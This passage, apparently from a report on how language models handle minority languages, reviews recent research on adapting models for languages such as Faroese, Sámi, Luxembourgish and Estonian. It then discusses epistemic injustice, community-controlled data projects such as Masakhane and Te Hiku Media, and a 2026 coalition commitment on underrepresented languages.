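A developer can also train a finished model further on one language. In *Family Matters*, Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025) did this for Faroese with two small English models. Only 95 million words of Faroese web text were available, so they trained the models on it in five passes.

Their grammar test, like Chen and Jumelet's, paired correct sentences with damaged ones, for example with two words swapped. The comprehension tests paired right and wrong statements about a text. Guessing would score 50% on either kind of test. Training on Faroese raised the larger model's (360 million parameters) grammar score from 61.0% to 89.2%, but its comprehension score only from 57.2% to 66.3%.

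Kunz and colleagues then tried training the English model on one or more Scandinavian languages before Faroese. The table shows the results for the larger model when they updated all its parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a value of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The last column is chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

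| Training before Faroese | Perplexity | Grammar (%) | Comprehension (%) | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.20 | 89.2 | 66.3 | 21.9 |
| English, then Danish | 3.74 | 90.2 | 74.3 | 27.3 |
| English, then Icelandic | 3.69 | 91.5 | 73.3 | 28.6 |
| English, then five languages together | 4.01 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 24.1 |
| Five models merged, Icelandic favoured | 3.63 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 29.8 |

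Every Scandinavian starting point in the table beat the English-only one. Across both model sizes and two training methods, Icelandic most often gave the best grammar scores, while Danish did slightly better in comprehension. Icelandic is closest to Faroese in vocabulary and word endings, but Danish is slightly closer in sentence structure and has far more text. The comprehension gains were less consistent than they appear in the table. Icelandic beat the English-only starting point in 17 of 20 grammar comparisons but only 11 of 20 comprehension comparisons.

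Merging combines the parameters of separately trained models. If θ₀ stands for the original English model's parameters and θᵢ for those after training on language i, the basic calculation is

θ = θ₀ + Σ αᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀)

where the weight αᵢ sets how much each language counts. The method in this study also discards half of each model's changes and resolves conflicts between the rest. If Icelandic and Danish training strongly raised a parameter and Swedish training slightly lowered it, the merged model would ignore the Swedish change. Developers can adjust the weights without training on the donor languages again.

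Merging worked less well with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, training on the five languages together gave the lowest perplexity.

Kunz and colleagues repeated the experiment for Northern Sámi and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany. Czech and Polish helped Sorbian more than German did, and Finnish helped Sámi more than Norwegian or Swedish did. So the best donor language is not necessarily the majority language that surrounds the speakers.

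### Knowledge and norms from the same donor

A related language supplies knowledge that a small language has too little text to provide, but it can also bring in its own norms. In the toy model of smoothing, suppose speakers of a related language state the optional pronoun 40% of the time, compared with 20% in the minority language and 90% in English. With 1,000 minority-language examples, borrowing from English gave an estimate of 55%, while borrowing from the related language gives 30%. This is much closer to the correct 20%, but the estimate now leans towards the related language, and readers may find the remaining error harder to notice.

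Kunz and colleagues measured the knowledge a model gained, but not whether it also carried over Icelandic norms. Their grammar test compares correct Faroese with corrupted Faroese, not Faroese constructions with Icelandic ones, so a model that always preferred Icelandic phrasing could still score well.

Kunz and colleagues found that many summaries by the adapted models mixed languages, though they did not count these cases. One summary began in Faroese, changed to something like Danish or Norwegian, then to something resembling Icelandic, and ended in Faroese. The mixing did not appear when the models merely continued sentences, and the summarising models had also trained on a small set of summaries by Claude Sonnet 4. The mixing could therefore come from the donor languages, the machine-written summaries or the small size of that set.

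The Sámi results come closer to showing both effects. Sámi and Finnish verbs change with their subject, but Norwegian and Swedish verbs do not. The table gives perplexity and subject–verb agreement accuracy after training all the model's parameters.

| Training before Sámi | Perplexity | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 6.52 | 80.5 |
| English, then Finnish | 6.09 | 82.2 |
| English, then Norwegian | 6.27 | 79.7 |
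| English, then Swedish | 6.39 | 79.9 |

Training on Norwegian and Swedish improved the model's predictions of Sámi text but slightly worsened its verb agreement, as expected if the model had carried over their pattern of using the same verb form for every subject. But the drop was less than one percentage point, and with LoRA both languages improved agreement. The test also covers only agreement errors, which are ungrammatical, so it can't detect Norwegian or Swedish norms in fluent text.

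A better experiment would first train one of two copies of a model on the donor language, then train both on the same minority-language text. Researchers would then compare how well the two copies process the minority language and how they use constructions that differ between the two languages. The Catalan test with prepositions shows how to compare the constructions. For Faroese, linguists could use the existing error categories for Icelandic and mainland Scandinavian words.

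### Distillation and synthetic text

In distillation, a small student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher model. *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested translation into English from the languages in a 200-language benchmark. Small models fell furthest behind in low-resource languages. The researchers then tried distillation on four languages, mainly Luxembourgish.

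Distillation addresses the lack of parallel data. Song and colleagues collected 621,033 Luxembourgish texts, mostly from news articles and dictionary examples, and had a teacher model translate them into English. They then trained student models on the pairs to translate in both directions. Human reviewers marked 92% of a sample of GPT-4o's translations as fully correct.

The table compares one student with two larger models. The scores are spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words.

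| Model | News, into Luxembourgish | FLORES, into Luxembourgish | FLORES, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B), before training | 5.8 | 4.6 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), taught by GPT-4o mini | 44.6 | 23.5 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 24.4 | 22.6 | 34.0 |
| NLLB (3.3B) | 20.0 | 31.1 | 48.5 |

The news result overstates the student model's ability because the test articles resemble its training text. On the general FLORES test, the student slightly outperformed a model about 35 times its size at translating into Luxembourgish, but NLLB, a dedicated translation model, did much better than both.

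Distillation also requires a teacher model that performs well in the language. In translation into Khasi, a language of north-eastern India, the student model distilled from GPT-4o mini scored 0.51 out of 1, while the one distilled from Llama 3.3 scored only 0.17. Song and colleagues treat 0.8 as the threshold for a good translation. The experiment used only 10,000 sentences, and the language model that assigned the scores may itself be weak in Khasi.

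Training on translation weakened other abilities. Gemma's average on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, fell from 0.67 to 0.62 after training to translate into Luxembourgish and to 0.59 after training in the other direction. Song and colleagues call the changes minor, but they might matter to a community that wants a chatbot as well as a translator.

A model trained this way imitates human authors when it writes Luxembourgish, because the teacher supplied only the English. This preserves distinctions that English lacks. If Swahili speakers wrote *wali* for cooked rice, a teacher could translate it as "rice", and the student would still learn to produce *wali* in sentences about meals. The same arrangement helped in the earlier experiment with synthetic Faroese pairs.

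The protection disappears when a model trained mostly on English writes the minority-language side, as Claude did for the Faroese summaries. A student model can closely reproduce its teacher's patterns. NLLB sometimes stopped translating too early, and Song and colleagues found that its students did the same. English-like phrasing could presumably pass from teacher to student in the same way, but their study measured the knowledge that synthetic data supplies, not the linguistic norms that come with it.

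### Tuning the last layers

Some remedies change only the parts of a model that seem responsible for a fault. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to stop models from answering in the wrong language. With the logit lens, the researchers found that English words dominated most layers of Qwen3-32B and that the requested language overtook English only after layer 55. They therefore fine-tuned only the last two layers, about 1.5 billion parameters. The training examples were business questions from MMLU, with reasoning and answers in the language of the question.

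Tamo and colleagues then tested the model on other MMLU subjects, giving the instructions in English and the question in another language.

| Layers tuned | Answers in the right language (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 60.5 |
| All | 99.9 | 78.8 |
| Last two | 99.6 | 74.4 |
| Random selection | 98.3 | 1.7 |

The method works well for its purpose, which is to make the model answer in the right language. Tuning random layers also produced the right language but destroyed the model's ability to answer, so the choice of layers matters. However, all six languages tested are large, and the method depends on a program that can identify the output language. Such a program may not exist for a small language, or may confuse it with a closely related one.

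The fix also doesn't address majority-language bias in fluent text. A Hungarian answer that called a younger brother *bátyám* would count as a success because it is in Hungarian. Training left the middle-layer representations almost unchanged, which Tamo and colleagues regard as an advantage because it preserves the model's reasoning. If those layers also contain English assumptions about meaning or culture, the method preserves those assumptions too.

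### Context, dictionaries and grammar notes

When a source sentence leaves out something that the translation needs, the surrounding text sometimes supplies it. In *The Two Towers for Estonian-Centric and Finno-Ugric Machine Translation*, Fishel and Yankovskaya (2026) built models that translate whole paragraphs. Much of their training data came from an older collection of separately translated sentences, so they matched the sentences with the original documents and regrouped them.

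Estonian uses *tema* for both "he" and "she", so translating from it is a good test of whether a model uses context. Fishel and Yankovskaya took news paragraphs that gave a person's first name and made a second copy of each with a name of the other gender. A pair counted as correct only if both translations used the right gender throughout. Their larger model made one mistake in 37 pairs when translating into English, and the smaller one made four in 33. They did not test a model trained on single sentences, so the result does not prove that training on paragraphs was responsible for the accuracy. A similar system could use an earlier sentence to determine that a brother is younger.

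Users can also give the model information without retraining it. As with idioms, a program can add dictionary entries to the prompt, or the user can add a grammar note or a few sample translations. This addresses gaps in the model's knowledge, and corrections take effect at once. For the rice sentence, a dictionary would help if it distinguished *mchele* (raw rice) from *wali* (cooked rice), but not if it translated both as "rice".

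Sample translations seem to help more than grammatical explanations. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aycock and colleagues, who gave models a grammar book for a language with almost no digital text and concluded that nearly all of the models' understanding came from parallel sentences rather than grammatical explanations. This is discouraging for communities that have a good grammar book but few translations. But scores for overall translation quality could miss the benefit of a note on one distinction, such as that between raw and cooked rice.

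Examples in the prompt also require a model that can use them. In the Faroese study, each prompt included five sample translations. Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, scored 40.2 on chrF++, about ten points above the best small model trained on Faroese. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the small models learned little from the examples and understood English poorly.

Naming the language of a sentence, or asking a model to revise its own translation, can bring out knowledge the model already has. These methods need few resources, but they can't supply a word or construction that the model never learned.

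### General and dedicated models

A community can rely on a general multilingual model or support one built for its own language or region. The two options overlap because many dedicated models start from a general one. For example, Fishel and Yankovskaya further trained Tower+, a translation model that did not officially support Estonian, on Estonian and 23 smaller Finno-Ugric languages and varieties.

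Their larger model, Tähetorn, has 9 billion parameters and scores nearly as well as much larger commercial systems. The table shows its average scores for translation from 12 languages into Estonian on WMT24++, a test that includes news, literature and speech. Both measures are learned quality scores from 0 to 1, but only xCOMET compares the output with a human translation.

| System | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
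|---|---|---|
| Tähetorn | 0.623 | 0.793 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.620 | 0.826 |
| DeepL | 0.594 | 0.764 |

Tähetorn's tiny lead over GPT-5.2 on COMETKiwi deserves little weight, because Fishel and Yankovskaya selected the training data with another version of that measure. GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead on xCOMET, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. But anyone can download and adapt Tähetorn, and it beat DeepL on both measures.

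Results for the smaller languages were much weaker. Translation from Estonian scored 47.5 chrF++ into Võro, a close relative spoken in southern Estonia, but only 16.0 into Kazym Khanty, a variety spoken in Siberia. Fishel and Yankovskaya did not compare these results with GPT-5.2. Averages for nine of the languages were about two points higher than those of an earlier regional system. Sharing a model with larger related languages therefore helped somewhat but did not make up for the lack of text.

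The best case for dedicated models comes from narrower tasks. The 360-million-parameter Faroese models outperformed Apertus, which is more than 20 times as large, on the grammar test. The best of them scored 93.1%, and Apertus scored 87.2%. *SozKZ* (2026), which describes small models trained from scratch on Kazakh, cites Jais, an Arabic–English model that outperformed multilingual models on Arabic tests. Single-language models also made fewer errors than multilingual ones in the Catalan preposition test, which is some evidence that they follow the language's norms more closely.

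General models are stronger when a task requires knowledge or reasoning as well as good grammar. Apertus slightly outperformed the best small model in Faroese comprehension and far outperformed it in translation. The small models could not summarise a text until Kunz and colleagues trained them to. When the small models continued sentences, Faroese linguists rated their vocabulary much higher than their coherence. The Bangla-specific models that could not hold a simple conversation had a similar weakness.

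Training costs vary widely, and some are shared across languages. Training Apertus took up to 4,096 graphics processors and 15 trillion tokens, but that expense covers every language in the model. Fishel and Yankovskaya used 256 processors and about 800 million pairs of text segments, 84% of them synthetic by word count. Song and colleagues needed only four processors for their small translation models. Small models are also cheaper to run and can work offline, which matters for confidential documents.

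The developer of a general model pays for its upkeep but decides how much attention each language gets. As Apertus 1.5 neared completion, code and mathematics took up a growing share of its training text, and speakers of small languages have even less influence over the mix in a commercial model. A dedicated model avoids dependence on such a developer, but someone has to retrain it when better base models appear. Fishel and Yankovskaya made retraining easier for others by publishing their data and scripts. A regional model can spread the work across several languages, although the largest of them may become the new source of bias.

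With either kind of model, speakers need to know whether a new version has improved their language. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports that scores on an Igbo test changed by up to 16 percentage points between successive saved versions of the same model during training. German scores changed by about one point. The Igbo test has only 100 questions. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

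√( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on an Igbo test, the standard error of its score is 4.9 percentage points, so an apparent gain of five points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,400 questions, which people fluent in Igbo would have to write or check.

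## Whether the bias is an injustice, and who should decide the remedy

Some researchers argue that a pattern of translation errors by a language model, such as turning cooked rice into raw rice, also wrongs the people who speak a minority language. If they are right, making the system more accurate may not be enough, because speakers would also have a claim to help build it and to control what they contribute.

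### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to someone as a knower, meaning someone who has knowledge and can pass it on. Fricker distinguishes this wrong from an unfair distribution of schools, books or software. She describes two kinds of epistemic injustice. In testimonial injustice, listeners give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because of his race. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to make an important experience understood because their society has no shared concept for it. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment. Before that term existed, women who were harassed had trouble explaining what was wrong, partly because the people who shaped public language had rarely been in their position.

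Bella and colleagues, among them Paula Helm of the University of Amsterdam, apply this idea to language technology. Their argument has four steps:

1. Communities have notions that their own languages express and that other languages may not.
2. Language technology represents some of these notions less precisely than those of dominant languages.
3. This follows partly from how developers design systems and do research.
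4. Speakers who use the technology are therefore less able to express and share what they know.

Unlike the women in Fricker's example, who had no word for harassment, Hungarian speakers have a word for a younger brother, and only the software lacks the distinction. The harm therefore depends on how much people must communicate through software. It is small for a farmer talking to neighbours but could be serious for a migrant who deals with officials through a translation app.

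### Notions that languages express

In South India, a polite speaker chooses among 16 words for a cousin, depending on age, gender and side of the family. In Kaxinawa, an Amazonian language, *siu'i* refers to people whom the speaker's community already knows, and implies that they may be blood relatives. One objection is that any language can explain such notions in a few more words, as English does with "younger brother". The argument still holds, because it requires only that some languages express an idea more concisely than others. But many of the errors are avoidable, since a translator could use the extra words.

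Bella and colleagues also unintentionally show how outsiders misrepresent a language, with a mistake that a Māori speaker would have caught at once. They write that the Māori word *teina* means "elder brother" when a man says it and "elder sister" when a woman does. It means a younger sibling of the same sex as the speaker, and the word for the elder one is *tuakana*.

### Bias in every system

Since no system treats all languages equally, unequal treatment alone can't be an injustice. Bella and colleagues therefore object only to bias against groups that are already disadvantaged, and aim to make bias fairer and more transparent rather than eliminate it.

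This reply makes the evidence harder to apply. The best-documented translation errors of this kind are in Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, whose speakers have their own states, schools and publishers. Fongbe speakers have a much stronger claim to being disadvantaged, but translation into Fongbe is so poor that losing a distinction between relatives is a minor problem by comparison. The argument applies best when a disadvantaged community gets fluent text that omits distinctions its language makes. Swahili may be such a case, but only a few examples have been published.

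### Scarce data and responsibility

On Fricker's account, hermeneutical injustice can arise from the way a society is organised, so the bias can be unjust even though nobody decided that Northern Sámi should have little text online. Bella and colleagues also point to choices people made. From 2013 to 2021, 83% of the papers accepted at the main conference in computational linguistics were about English, explicitly or implicitly. Researchers who work on small languages often can't read them, and speakers tend to serve as annotators rather than partners.

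Scarcity also has social causes. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, prefers "under resourced" to "low resourced", arguing in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) that the usual term insults a community that still has native speakers. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, calls the shortage a problem of society and not just of data. It adds that some existing data is hard to obtain without ties to a particular university in a particular country. The contrast between Breton and Swahili on Wikipedia also suggests that public support matters.

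These replies show that people could have reduced much of the scarcity of text, but not all of it. Even with generous funding, Northern Sámi speakers could write only a small fraction of what Finnish speakers do. Bella and colleagues also limit their concept of bias to design faults, while much of the models' measured weakness in small languages comes from a lack of text. Unequal investment in text may well be unfair, but it is closer to the unfair distribution that Fricker treats separately.

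### Shared languages and rough translations

Bella and colleagues object to software that forces the categories of one language on others, not to shared languages. A common language lets communities exchange ideas, which they count as a benefit to be weighed against diversity. They support the linguist Steven Bird's proposal that trade languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Hindi connect the local languages around them. They warn only that the connecting language tends to gain an advantage, as English and Hindi did in the lexical databases.

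Another objection is that a rough translation is better than none. This is often true for someone who wants the gist of a news article, but it is less convincing when the stakes are high and the reader can't see the error. Developers also have other options, such as showing both versions or telling the user that the target language requires more information.

### Evidence of harm to speakers

There is little evidence beyond test scores. In September 2023, *The Guardian* reported that growing reliance on translation apps was putting some asylum applications at risk. This is a serious harm, but translation errors could cause it whether or not they came from majority-language bias. The damage to the Greenlandic Wikipedia is well documented, though it affected a collection of text more directly than it affected people.

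A hypothetical medical example from the Gates Foundation comes closer to Fricker's idea. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports the foundation's warning that when a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, a model might translate this into English as she has "thrown away water". The woman knows that labour is beginning, but a nurse relying on the translation would not learn this from it.

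The largest feared harm is that people will stop using minority languages. In Massey University's *AI speaks English*, published in July 2026, the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga expects people to shift towards the languages that AI supports better, which could cause other languages to decline. The forecast is reasonable, but the article includes no measurements of this shift. Ranathunga's team has also seen a model write a mathematics problem in which a traveller brings Ceylon tea from Britain to Sri Lanka, where the tea comes from. Pupils would find this odd, but it is unclear whether it would make them learn less.

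Researchers could test the argument's last step directly by asking speakers of several languages to pass on a family history or medical instructions through a translation system, then recording which facts reach the listener. If speakers of disadvantaged languages lost more of the facts that depend on distinctions their languages make, this would be much better evidence of the alleged injustice than a translation score.

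### LiveLanguage and its database

Bella and colleagues conclude that speakers should help design language technology and hold rights over the results. They try to put this into practice through LiveLanguage, an initiative that builds dictionaries and similar resources with local institutions. The community sets the goals and keeps the intellectual property. A local university or language centre chooses the languages and vocabulary, recruits people and manages the work, while LiveLanguage supplies software and advice. The institution can then share its dictionary with the global database or keep it to itself.

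They give the example of a project to teach children minority languages of the Italian Alps, such as Ladin and Cimbrian. It would focus on basic vocabulary, use German and Italian as the connecting languages, and rely on teachers, students and enthusiasts. A community that wanted to preserve its cooking traditions would choose different words and experts.

The global database is the Universal Knowledge Core, which records gaps as well as words. For example, it connects the Swahili *mchele* to "uncooked rice", places that concept under the broader "rice", and records that Swahili has no word for the broader concept. A translation program that used this entry could detect that translating "rice" into Swahili requires choosing a more specific word. Concepts specific to one language, such as raw brown rice in Japanese, can stay in that language's own part of the database.

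This design explains why the database scores zero for bias on its makers' own test, but the database covers languages very unevenly. In early 2024 it had about 1.9 million words from more than 2,100 languages. Only about 150 of those languages (7%) had more than 1,000 words, while major European languages had over 50,000 each. The design can represent every distinction in Swahili, but it is of little use for a language whose words nobody has entered.

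The database lists about 39,000 cases in which a language lacks a word for a concept, and more than 38,000 of them concern kinship. Bella and colleagues collected these from ethnographic records and their own fieldwork. So experts with good records can correct some of the bias across hundreds of languages without a separate partnership for each.

The case for participation therefore rests partly on Bella and colleagues' argument that it makes a project more useful and motivates people to contribute. This is plausible, but they don't compare participatory projects with ones run from outside. Participation is also limited within LiveLanguage. Communities control their own dictionaries, but in 2024 the University of Trento in Italy still maintained the central database. LiveLanguage's makers planned to hand this role to a foundation with advisers from various language communities.

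### Masakhane

Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, gives speakers a larger role by making them the researchers. The engineer Jade Abbott founded it in 2019, according to Stellenbosch University. By February 2020, over 35 contributors had published translation results for more than 38 African languages. Its website lists more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries.

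The network refuses what it calls "parachute research", in which outsiders bring a project of no clear value to its mission. It also objects to treating Africans only as sources of data. Its African Languages Hub aims to serve one billion people in more than 50 languages by 2029. The network's data collection handbook includes templates for consent and licensing.

Masakhane wants Africans to keep ultimate ownership of their data and to know how others use it. It also publishes data and code so that others can build on them. These aims can conflict, because the creators of a public dataset have little control over what companies do with it.

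### Te Hiku Media and Māori data

Te Hiku Media resolves this conflict in favour of control. The organisation belongs collectively to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. It has built speech tools from its own radio archive, which holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) reports that Te Hiku Media uses only recordings given with full consent, and that contributors keep ownership.

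Te Hiku Media's licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship. The version for Kaituhi, its transcription tool, forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Te Hiku Media says that colonisation has held back Māori innovation, and that simply opening its tools and data would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally". New Zealand's government has adopted the licence, with permission, as the default for Māori cultural content made with one of its digital labs.

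Physical control of the data matters too. RNZ (2026) reports that a new storage network, designed by the Māori organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga, will let tribes and other groups keep their data under Māori control.

Community control hasn't prevented good results. Cleary (2024), citing *Time* magazine, reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92% accurate, which is better than similar systems from large companies. This figure measures transcription, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would write natural Māori.

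Under the restriction, a general chatbot that can't learn from Te Hiku's recordings may have to rely on poorer text from the web and so give Māori speakers worse answers. Te Hiku's owners can reasonably accept this drawback because they represent many of the people it affects. Some other languages have no such body. Swahili speakers, for example, live in several countries, and no single institution can consent for all of them. Even where an institution exists, it may prefer the standard language to the way most people talk, a conflict that also arises in Catalan.

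### The 2026 joint commitment

On 21 September 2026, a coalition set a goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 organisations and one individual, an archbishop, as signatories. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, Senegal's telecommunications ministry and Masakhane. Meta, xAI, the main Chinese developers and Te Hiku Media are not on the list.

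The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* names four areas of work. The last column of the table lists what outsiders could check in each area.

| Area | Promise | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Shared data under open licences | Which datasets appear, in which languages and on what terms |
| Progress | Benchmarks that measure real gains | Whether developers publish scores for each language |
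| Tools | Models and applications that any developer can use | Whether the tools are available and speakers find them useful |
| Safety | Respect for privacy, consent and data sovereignty | Whether contributors agreed to each use of their data |

For now, outsiders can check little beyond the list of signatories. The text doesn't name the languages, define what counts as being able to use a tool, set interim targets or state what each signatory will contribute. The coalition plans to work out its structure and governance over the coming year. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments, and the signatories promise to report on their progress. One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), wrote that scale matters only if there is follow-through, and called on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

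Because the goal is measured by the number of people, it favours large languages. The 25,000 speakers of Northern Sámi are less than 0.001 per cent of 3.4 billion, so the coalition could come very close to its target without helping any of them.

The commitment states that technology is no longer the barrier and calls for more data, benchmarks and investment, whereas Bella and colleagues argue that more data won't correct a design that can't represent the distinctions a community makes. Both support local ownership, but the commitment's preference for open licences would be hard to reconcile with Te Hiku's rules. If the benchmarks the commitment calls for count only correct answers to translated questions, a system that calls cooked rice raw could still pass.
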